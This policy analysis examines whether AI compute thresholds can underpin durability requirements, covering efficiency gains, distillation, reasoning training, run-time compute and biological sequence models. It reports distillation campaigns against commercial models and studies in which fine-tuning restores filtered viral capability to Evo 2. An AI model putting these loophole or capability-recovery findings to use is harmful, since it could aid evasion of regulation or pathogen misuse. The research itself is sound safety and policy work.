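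Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker overlooks the purpose of compute thresholds, which is only to identify models that deserve a closer look. Both sides accept that compute is an unreliable measure of risk. A crude measure is good enough for requiring a developer to send a notification and run some tests, but much less adequate for requiring it to filter its training data, which leaves the model without knowledge that honest users want.

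### From general ability to a specific hazard

A durability requirement is about particular dangers, and a model's general ability only partly predicts its particular skills. Ho and colleagues found that their single capability number explained on average 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The remaining variation had a pattern, with Anthropic's Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on images. These companies compete for many of the same customers, and models that developers specialise on purpose could differ by much more.

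The measure in their data that comes closest to a hazard is the length of task a model can complete half the time. The research organisation METR measures that length by how long a skilled human needs for the task. The capability number explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this length. This is modest support for using general ability as a stand-in for automated hacking ability, which requires long chains of correct steps. It gives little support for doing the same in biology, where danger depends more on what the model knows.

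*Deep Ignorance* shows that models with similar general ability can differ substantially in hazard. Its filtered and unfiltered models used practically the same training compute and differed mainly in their knowledge of hazardous biology, so no compute threshold could distinguish them.

Training compute tracks general ability fairly closely among models of the same generation and training recipe. The link between general ability and a given hazard is weaker and depends on what was in the training data. Only the first link has been measured across many models. The relationship between training compute and, for example, how much a model would help a would-be poisoner is still mostly inferred.

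### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency is the gain in performance per FLOP that comes from better methods and data. Researchers usually express it as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. The best-known estimate, from Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024), is a factor of about three. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, expresses the same result as a halving of the compute needed roughly every eight months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100 processors in 2022 and would need only about 1,000 in 2024.

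That estimate covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023, so it leaves out most of what developers have since gained from post-training. Ho and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with their capability scale. They wrote a model's capability as

*S* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *q*,

where *k* is the gain from extra compute and *q* is the quality of the methods. They first estimated *k* within each of three Llama families, where the methods stay the same and only compute varies, and got an average of 0.168. They then calculated *q* for models at the frontier of capability and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Holding *S* fixed, the compute needed falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

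The uncertainty is very large, and most of it comes from *k*. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must account for more of the observed progress. Estimating *k* from the original Llama family alone gives a factor of 5 a year, Llama 2 gives 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Allowing for statistical error as well, the range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods at each date, rather than the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

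The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is based in Berkeley and argues for international limits on AI development. Scher measured what he calls catch-up progress, or how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls after someone first reaches it. He took capability scores from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each level of capability, he selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through their compute over time.

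The median line fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted by Scher's judgement of which levels were most informative gave a factor of nearly 60. Scher does not fully trust either number. He expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true factor lay between 2 and 200.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, objected that the method looked unreliable because its detailed results ranged from about 1 to more than 19,000. He suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had driven the result. Scher removed both, and the median stayed at 16 while the weighted average fell to 44. Shah withdrew that criticism but still argued that developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. He agreed, however, that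 3 is too low for catch-up progress.

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from measuring different things. The figure of 3 is for pretraining alone, and the figure of 6 excludes distilled models. Scher's figures include post-training and whatever later developers learned from earlier models. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a durability requirement, because the rule has to deal with models that reach an already known level of danger with little compute. That rate is probably above 3 and below 60. A range of 6 to 20 is a reasonable working guess, though a regulator should not rely heavily on it.

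Two further findings make it risky to project any of these rates far ahead. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from the MIT FutureTech research group, finds that most pretraining gains of the past decade came from innovations that help more at larger scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which brought a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale. A rate measured near 10^25 FLOP may therefore slow as the amount of compute falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, the compute needed for general ability could fall much faster or much more slowly than the compute needed for a specific dangerous capability, depending on what the better data contain.

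### What 10^25 FLOP becomes

Suppose a model today needs 10^25 FLOP to reach some dangerous capability. The table shows the compute needed to reach the same capability later, at four of the rates above.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
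| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The value in the bottom right corner can't be correct, because it would mean matching a 10^25 FLOP model with less than a four-hundredth of the compute used to train the small research models in *Deep Ignorance*. Rates like 60 might hold for a few months after a breakthrough, but they are very unlikely to last three years.

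Even the slower rates are troubling. If the compute needed for the dangerous ability falls 6-fold each year, it drops below 10^23 FLOP after about two years and seven months. The European Commission does not usually count models trained with less compute than that as general-purpose. At 3-fold a year, the drop takes a little over four years.

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose control of AI, that a threshold for dangerous models has to fall as efficiency improves, and that compute-based governance probably becomes infeasible once a single consumer processor can train one. A single H100, a data-centre chip, delivers about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP in a year at half its peak speed. That would be enough to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^25 FLOP today after almost six years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or after about three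 and a half years if it improves sixfold.

### Two aims that pull in opposite directions

A compute threshold can be meant to catch the most advanced models of the day, whatever they can do. Heim and Koessler read the EU AI Act as having this aim. They estimate that training compute for notable models grows about fourfold each year, so a threshold with this aim must rise at roughly the same pace. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

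Hooker proposes replacing the fixed compute threshold with a percentile, so that regulators look each year at the top 5 to 10% of models on an index of several measures. She compares this to the European Union's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and changes as incomes do.

A durability requirement guards against a hazard that stays the same as the best models improve. In that respect it resembles the legal limit on alcohol in a driver's blood, which Hooker lists among fixed thresholds that work. But a fixed number of FLOP would not keep the limit on the hazard fixed, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several times over every year. The FLOP threshold would have to fall too.

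A single compute threshold in a statute cannot follow both the frontier and the hazard for long. If two thresholds start at 10^25 FLOP, and each year one is multiplied by 4 to follow the frontier while the other is divided by 3 to follow the hazard, then after three years they stand at 6.4 × 10^26 and 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,700 times apart.

The hazard threshold needs to fall no faster than the compute required to reach a given capability. Heim and Koessler point out that society may also adapt, through better screening or defences, so that the same capability does less harm. The threshold could then fall more slowly, or even rise. This is plausible for software vulnerabilities, which defenders can also use AI to find and repair. It seems less likely in biology, where a defence may take years to build.

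### Why a falling threshold catches more harmless models

Even a fixed threshold covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Lowering the threshold adds to this growth, because many more developers can afford smaller runs. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $260,000, and one of 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP costs about $32,000. These costs would be even lower by the time the threshold reached those levels, because hardware improves.

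Most of the additional models would be harmless. The hazard threshold has to be based on the most efficient developers, who can reach a dangerous ability with the least compute. A developer with older methods or poorer data could use the same FLOP and get a far weaker model, which the threshold would still cover. Hooker gives the further example of multilingual models, which tend to need more compute for each language added. A low compute threshold would burden developers trying to widen access, and it wouldn't make anyone safer.

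The chance *p* that a newly covered model is dangerous falls as the compute threshold is lowered. Suppose that ten of the 165 models above 10^25 FLOP would be dangerous after tampering, which makes *p* about 6%. If lowering the threshold to 10^24 added another 1,000 models and only five of them were dangerous, *p* for the new group would be 0.5%. If the harm averted by covering a dangerous model is 100 times the cost of compliance per model, covering the first group is worthwhile and covering the second is not. The rule would then need some other way to find the five dangerous models in the second group.

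For now, Heim and Koessler advise regulators against setting the threshold in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. This would account for efficiency gains, but there is no agreed performance measure for the adjustment, the result is known only after training, and companies could game the benchmarks used to calculate it.

The estimates vary widely enough to warrant caution. If a regulator lowered its threshold by a factor of 3 each year while the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 6, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 each year, the threshold would be about 150 times too high. A regulator that assumed a factor of 16 when the true factor was 3 would set the threshold too low and cover many harmless models.

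### How long a fixed threshold lasts for open weights

Dangerous abilities will probably appear first in closed models, and open-weight models will match them later. Whether a fixed threshold still works when it is needed depends on the length of that lag. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, frontier models gain about 0.55 units a year, so the 0.2-unit gap that separated the ten strongest models in late 2025 corresponds to a little over four months of progress.

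Suppose a closed model trained with 5 × 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP is the first to reach some dangerous level of capability. The table shows how long it would be until an efficient developer could match that model with less than 10^25 FLOP and so fall below the European threshold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | First model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP | First model used 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 18 months | 25 months |
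| 6 times | 11 months | 15 months |
| 16 times | 7 months | 10 months |
| 60 times | 5 months | 7 months |

An open-weight developer who catches up within four months would need more than 10^25 FLOP at any of these rates. The threshold would cover its model, but a lag this short is worse for society than a longer one because regulators have very little time to prepare. A developer who takes a year would fall below the threshold if the first model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the compute needed to match it fell sixfold a year.

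Some open-weight developers already train models with well under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored about 66 on the Artificial Analysis index that Scher used, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. In his exchange with Scher, Shah forecast that by 29 September 2026 some model would score 65 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and gave an 80% range of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. His central forecast amounts to a thirteenfold reduction in one year, and even the top of his range is a tenth of the European threshold.

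## How do distillation and other uncounted compute bring capable models under a threshold?

Developers can match an older model with a fraction of its compute partly because they can build on compute that someone else has used. The main method is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller or cheaper model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A threshold that counts only the compute used to train the student leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Reward models, longer computation at run time and improvements that other people make after release also increase a model's capability without increasing the compute counted.

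### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer has the teacher answer a small starting set of questions or tasks, often several times each. The teacher can also generate new questions, so a little real data grows into a large pool. The developer throws out wrong or badly written answers and trains the student on the rest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats distillation as a special case of synthetic data, which is training data generated by a model. Here the generator is a stronger model whose capability the developer wants to transfer.

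Anyone with access to a chatbot can distill it, because a student model can learn from finished text alone. A developer that holds the teacher's weights can also train the student to reproduce the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the text because they include the other words that would have fitted.

A student model needs less training compute because its training data is better. Web text contains many errors and irrelevant material, while a strong teacher model's answers are mostly correct, set out step by step, and focused on the skill the developer wants. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, gives the early example of DistilBERT, a student of Google's language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40%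 fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, reviewed other estimates and concluded that distillation can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. This figure is uncertain. In one experiment, distilled models matched undistilled ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. Some of the larger ratios only compare a student model with its bigger teacher, which may still be the better model.

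### What a full count would include

A full count of compute includes the student's training, the teacher's training, and the generation of the teacher's outputs. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a teacher with 400 billion active parameters on 21 trillion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of training text. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so this step adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The company then trains a student with 50 billion active parameters on ten trillion tokens, including the trillion the teacher generated, which takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and publishes the student's weights.

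| Counting rule | Student's total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 3.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Student's training and the teacher's outputs | 3.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Student's training, teacher's outputs and teacher's training | 5.4 × 10^25 | Yes |

The EU guidelines use the middle rule. Developers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data are not public, and a developer that generates 100 answers and keeps the best 10 must count all 100. Developers need not count the teacher's training or the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be indistinguishable from other public data. If the company published the teacher's trillion tokens, the student's total would drop back to 3 × 10^24. For the student to pass 10^25 under these guidelines, the teacher would have to generate almost nine trillion tokens, nearly as much text as the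 student trains on.

The rules are less clear when one company makes both the original and the distilled model. The guidelines treat anything a provider does to a model after its large pretraining run as further development of that model, and they mention distillation as one technique that blurs the boundary. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets this to mean that the original model's compute counts when deciding whether a distilled variant is a general-purpose model. That interpretation probably doesn't apply to a student model with its own pretraining run. *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, notes that under the draft guidelines a second large pretraining run by the same company produced a distinct model.

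Pistillo and Villalobos, who wrote before the guidelines appeared, describe how a developer could exploit such a gap by training a teacher above the threshold, never putting it on the market, and releasing only the student. They propose either covering every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold or dividing the threshold by ten for distilled models, which would make it 10^24 FLOP in Europe. Either rule would cover the student in the example.

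Covering every student would also catch many harmless models, since one large teacher can have hundreds of tiny students. In one example, the Commission estimates that a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens takes about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^24 would exclude it. For open-weight models the lower threshold seems better, even though nobody has properly measured the factor of ten.

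### Distilled models in practice

DeepSeek released six student models along with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists their sizes as 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek fine-tuned existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families rather than pretraining the students itself. It trained each one on the same set of about 800,000 samples, going through the set two or three times.

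No sample could exceed 32,768 tokens, so fine-tuning the largest student took at most 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about one three-hundredth of the European threshold. Yet the students with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematical reasoning, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that distillation worked better than training small models directly with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error from scores on its answers.

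Under the EU guidelines, the largest student's total must include the compute used to train the Llama model it started from. If Meta pretrained that model on as much text as Llama 3.1 405B, this adds about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total stays under the threshold. Adding the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train R1 would bring the total to about 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold but well within the permitted error.

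Counting this compute toward a threshold would still trigger requirements too late for data filtering. Meta and Alibaba had finished pretraining the base models before DeepSeek started distilling into them, so DeepSeek could not have removed anything from the pretraining data. Regulators would have to apply a durability requirement to the companies that publish base models, or accept a weaker safeguard from those who distil into them.

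DeepSeek used 106,000 labelled prompts to train R1 to handle unsafe requests, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found no documented safety training for the models distilled from R1. For open-weight models, the abilities transferred through distillation matter more than the missing refusals.

Large companies also distil their own models, because smaller ones are cheaper to run. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models by distilling them from a larger one, Behemoth. Meta "codistilled" the mid-sized model, Maverick, meaning that Maverick learned from Behemoth while Behemoth was still in training. In codistillation, the teacher produces its outputs during its own training, so even the compute used to generate them is hard to assign to the student.

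Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget, and calls this an extreme case. At that proportion, counting the generation would push a model over the threshold only if it had already reached about three-quarters of it.

### When the teacher belongs to another company

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to extract Claude's abilities, mainly in coding, tool use and reasoning. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

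In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also argued that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. OpenAI linked a July campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that more than 4,000 users made 16,000 requests, which were not necessarily successful.

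These accusations come from competitors and from a government in a trade dispute with China. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, reports that Chinese officials defended the practice as a standard technique. The American advisory is also careless in places. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI each traced such traffic on their own systems, and Reuters found Chinese papers and patents that describe training on American models' answers. Large-scale distillation very probably happened, though how much it contributed to any one model is unknown.

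A developer that distils from another company's model may be unable to report the teacher's compute. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the training compute or parameter counts of their leading models. The distiller knows how many tokens it received, but not how many operations it took to generate them or to train the teacher. An outside estimate would rarely be accurate to within the 30% that the Commission expects.

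Nearly all the uncounted compute went into training the teacher model. Generating the 16 million exchanges took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3% of the European threshold, if they averaged 2,000 tokens and Claude had 400 billion active parameters. Both assumptions are guesses.

A regulator could get around this by asking which models' outputs the developer trained on instead of counting FLOP. If the teacher is sold in Europe and was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, its developer should already have notified the European Commission. But web text now contains a lot of untraceable chatbot output, so the rule would need a minimum amount below which developers don't have to report. A minimum set as a share of training tokens would miss distillation on the scale of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples, which came to less than 0.2% of the text that Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. A developer that used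 fraudulent accounts to collect outputs would also have a strong reason not to report them.

Distillation can probably pass on dangerous skills as well as useful ones. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes training copies of one student model on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. Some copies learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, others from the answers and summaries that users normally see. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the copies given exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training, but after further training led only at the highest level of run-time compute tested. Both groups were distilled, so the comparison does not measure how much either gained over an undistilled model. If benign answers transfer hazardous skills, a developer that has filtered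 its pretraining data would have to screen the teacher's outputs too.

### Reasoning training and reward models

Reasoning training is post-training, usually by reinforcement learning, that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. It yields much more ability per FLOP than pretraining. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On hard mathematics problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, though o1 also used more compute on each answer.

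The figures for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, are firmer because DeepSeek published its methods. The model scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimates that those steps took a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model, DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the total is about 4 × 10^24, still well below the European threshold.

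The EU guidelines already count reasoning-training compute, so counting more kinds of compute cannot help, but giving reasoning training more weight might. For R1-Zero to reach 10^25 FLOP, each FLOP of reasoning training would have to count about ten times. The right weight is hard to choose. Epoch AI notes that researchers understand poorly how each training stage contributes to ability and how the stages interact, and the gain from reasoning training depends on how good the base model is. That gain is also unlikely to stay constant as companies spend more on reasoning training. A weight of ten that suits a model with 20% extra compute could badly overstate the ability of a model trained with as much compute for reasoning as for pretraining.

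An outsider can apply reasoning training to an open-weight model. Applying R1-Zero's training to a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-V3 would take a fifth of V3's training compute, less than the one-third at which the Commission treats a modifier as a provider. For American rules, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They used a scaling law in which loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15. Cutting loss by 2%, roughly the smallest improvement distinguishable from chance variation, then takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more. R1-Zero's training would exceed 15%, but o1's probably would not. The calculation is based on general text prediction, and reasoning training gains far more per FLOP.

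Reward models score answers during reinforcement learning. Their quality largely determines what the main model learns, and OpenAI's researchers credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The EU guidelines exclude the compute used to train reward models. The Commission could easily start counting it for developers that train their own, because the same logs record the work, but not for developers that use someone else's. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, in effect using it as a reward model. As in ordinary distillation, DeepSeek would be unable to report the compute behind Claude.

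### Run-time compute, tools and changes after release

A model can also perform better when its user spends more compute on each answer, either by letting it reason for longer or by generating hundreds of answers and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual per answer can substitute for about 100 times more training compute. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer can substitute for 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. Generating many answers helps most when they are easy to check, so it should help an attacker looking for a working software exploit more than one trying to grow a pathogen.

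They recommend adding the equivalent training compute to a model's total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 1,000 times the normal compute per answer would count as 10^26 FLOP. They doubt that many companies would exploit the gap, because it makes every request more expensive. That is reassuring for a service with millions of customers, but an attacker may have only a few hard questions and be willing to pay for each.

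With open weights, whoever downloads the model chooses how much compute to use, so the developer has no figure to report. A regulator could assume an amount in advance, but applying the hundredfold saving to every open-weight model would lower the European threshold to 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission starts to treat models as general-purpose.

Tools can also make a model more capable without using any more training compute. Epoch AI cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which makes the underlying model far more capable by connecting it to other software, and OpenAI's o3, which did significantly better with tools than without. A compute threshold cannot account for these gains, but evaluators can measure them by testing models with good tools.

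Outsiders can also enlarge a released model by adding untrained parameters and training the result, which takes 20% to 76% less compute than training from scratch. The EU guidelines partly address this by requiring developers to count the compute used to train any weights they build on. For expanded models, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the European threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP or, more cautiously, 2 × 10^24. But someone other than the developer may expand an open-weight model after its release, so a lower threshold would have to apply to every open-weight model from the start. At 2 × 10^24, it would cover both DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

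Tracking everyone who modifies an open-weight model is impractical because there are so many modified versions and fine-tuning takes so little compute. Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama at the end of 2024, and fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train the original model.

### Whether the largest runs still come first

Despite its criticisms, Epoch AI expects new abilities to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Distillation lends this some support, since a student model needs a capable teacher to copy. The Reuters investigation found that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

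This helps less with open weights. As Barnett notes, a training threshold works only if the models that can be trained below it remain harmless, and a student much weaker than its teacher can still exceed a fixed level of danger if the teacher was far enough above it.

Regulators get some warning because a teacher model is trained before its students. If tests find a dangerous ability in a closed model, regulators can expect the ability to appear in models distilled from it, and could lower the compute threshold for open-weight models trained on its outputs. This depends on developers disclosing their teachers and on the teacher's owner having tested for the ability.

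## Why do small specialised models escape compute thresholds?

Specialised models need so little compute that they can stay under a threshold even when all of it is counted, unlike distilled models, which can stay under because the count leaves out their teachers' compute. A specialised model learns from one kind of data, such as protein sequences or weather records, and can be among the best models in the world at one kind of task. Biological models matter most for a durability requirement because some that help scientists design medicines could also help someone alter a pathogen, and their developers often publish the weights.

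### What biological models do

Proteins are chains of 20 common kinds of amino acid, and DNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide. Biologists write both as strings of letters, so a developer can train a model on them much as it would train a language model on text. Meta's ESM-2 was trained to fill in hidden letters in protein sequences. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 can also propose new proteins. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 was trained to predict the next letter of DNA, and it can estimate the effect of a genetic change and generate new sequences.

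These models can't answer exam questions or write software, so chatbot benchmarks don't apply to them. Researchers instead use specialised tests, such as comparing a model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 3B version | 3 billion | about 1.9 × 10^22 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Evo 2, 7B version | 7 billion | about 1.0 × 10^23 | 1% | Yes |
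| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11% | No |
| Evo 2, 40B version | 40 billion | about 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% | Yes |

EvolutionaryScale reported the ESM3 figure. The others are six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which is only approximate for Evo 2 because of its unusual architecture. EvolutionaryScale published the weights of a much smaller version of ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters.

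Compute matters less in biological AI because data is scarcer. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, estimate that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could be trained for as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public database of protein structures it learned from took decades to build and cost about $12 billion. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models, most of them released since September 2024, also suggests that data limits progress more than compute does, perhaps even more so for abilities relevant to misuse. Training compute ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP among the models for which Epoch AI could find or estimate it.

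### The American line and the European category

Executive Order 14110 set the reporting threshold for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data" at 10^23 operations instead of 10^26. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model that researchers estimated to be above this lower threshold. The threshold ended when the order was revoked in January 2025.

If the threshold had stayed in force, it would have covered the largest versions of Evo 2 and ESM3 but not ESM-2. The 7B version of Evo 2 is almost exactly at the threshold, so a small difference in counting method would decide whether it was covered.

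Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks falls outside the legal category of general-purpose models, even if it meets the usual test for that category, including the 10^23 FLOP minimum. The Commission's examples of excluded models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, include one for playing chess and one for modelling weather or physical systems. None of its examples is biological, but the same reasoning almost certainly excludes a model that only reads and writes protein or DNA sequences.

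The presumption at 10^25 FLOP applies only to general-purpose models, so lowering the threshold would not bring Evo 2 into scope. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but only general-purpose ones. A durability requirement tied to the systemic-risk class would therefore miss every narrow biological model, however dangerous or compute-intensive. Legislators would have to write a separate provision to cover these models.

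That provision would also need to reach universities, which produce most of the publicly documented models in Epoch AI's database. Under the AI Act, a developer places a model on the market when it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity. A university laboratory that posts weights alongside a journal article may not be supplying them commercially.

### How risky the tools are and how few have safeguards

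In 2025, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index of biological AI tools, work that RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* continues. The index rated 57 state-of-the-art tools and placed 13 (23%) in its "Red" category. Because it covered only leading tools, that percentage does not describe the field as a whole. According to Manlangit and colleagues' *AI enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, the ratings reflected misuse-relevant capability, maturity and availability. The index sensibly does not name the tools, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether the Red tools used more compute than the others.

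Few developers protect such models. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 3.2% of the models in its database and documented risk assessments for 2.5%. Large general language models make up more than half of the models with safeguards and more than half of those with risk assessments. Epoch AI found safeguards for 95% of the leading language models in the database and 1.4% of all the other models. It used a language model to extract most of its data but checked every reported safeguard by hand. Many of the unprotected models may not need protection, since nearly half the models in the database are for protein engineering or designing small drug-like molecules.

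When developers of biological models add safeguards, they often do so by filtering the training data. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether this protection survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the 7B version of Evo 2 on 110 genomes of harmful human viruses and held back 12 more for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria.

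The main measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing between at each step. DNA has four letters, so guessing gives a perplexity of 4. The original model scored 3.84 on the human viruses, barely better than guessing, so the filter had worked. After fine-tuning, the median perplexity fell to 2.16 on the genomes used for training but only to 3.55 on the 12 held-back genomes. The control model scored 3.73 on those 12, and the difference was not statistically significant.

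Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help a virus evade immunity, using a virus absent from all its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, while the original and the control did no better than chance. EVEscape, a much smaller tool built for this task, scored 0.8. Fine-tuning restored part of an ability relevant to misuse, but less than public software already provided. The researchers had to shorten the stretches of DNA the model could process, so their result may understate what a better-equipped attacker could recover.

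Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether fine-tuning could restore viral capabilities to the same version of Evo 2. Fine-tuning on some viruses quickly restored the model's ability to predict the sequences of their close relatives, but worked much less well for more distant ones. The average correlation between its predictions of mutation effects and laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after fine-tuning. That is still weak, but it is close to the score of ESM-2, whose training data included viruses. They also found that the filtered model's internal representations already contained some of the relevant information.

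Maiwald and colleagues compared protein models trained with and without viral proteins, before any tampering. As the models scaled from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much on non-viral proteins.

Neither this work nor the two Evo 2 studies shows how much harm a model could help cause. Maiwald and colleagues describe their scores as proxies and say that no benchmark yet connects them to biological risk for this kind of model. A durability requirement needs a maximum score for the tampered model, and nobody can yet say what that maximum should be for biological models.

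### A lower threshold for each hazard field

Restoring something like the American threshold, and setting similar ones for other hazardous fields, makes sense only if more compute brings more dangerous ability within the field. The evidence on that is mixed. Dangerous ability did rise with compute in Maiwald and colleagues' family of models. The largest model used about 375 times as much compute as the smallest, and its correlation with laboratory measurements of viral mutations was 0.196 higher.

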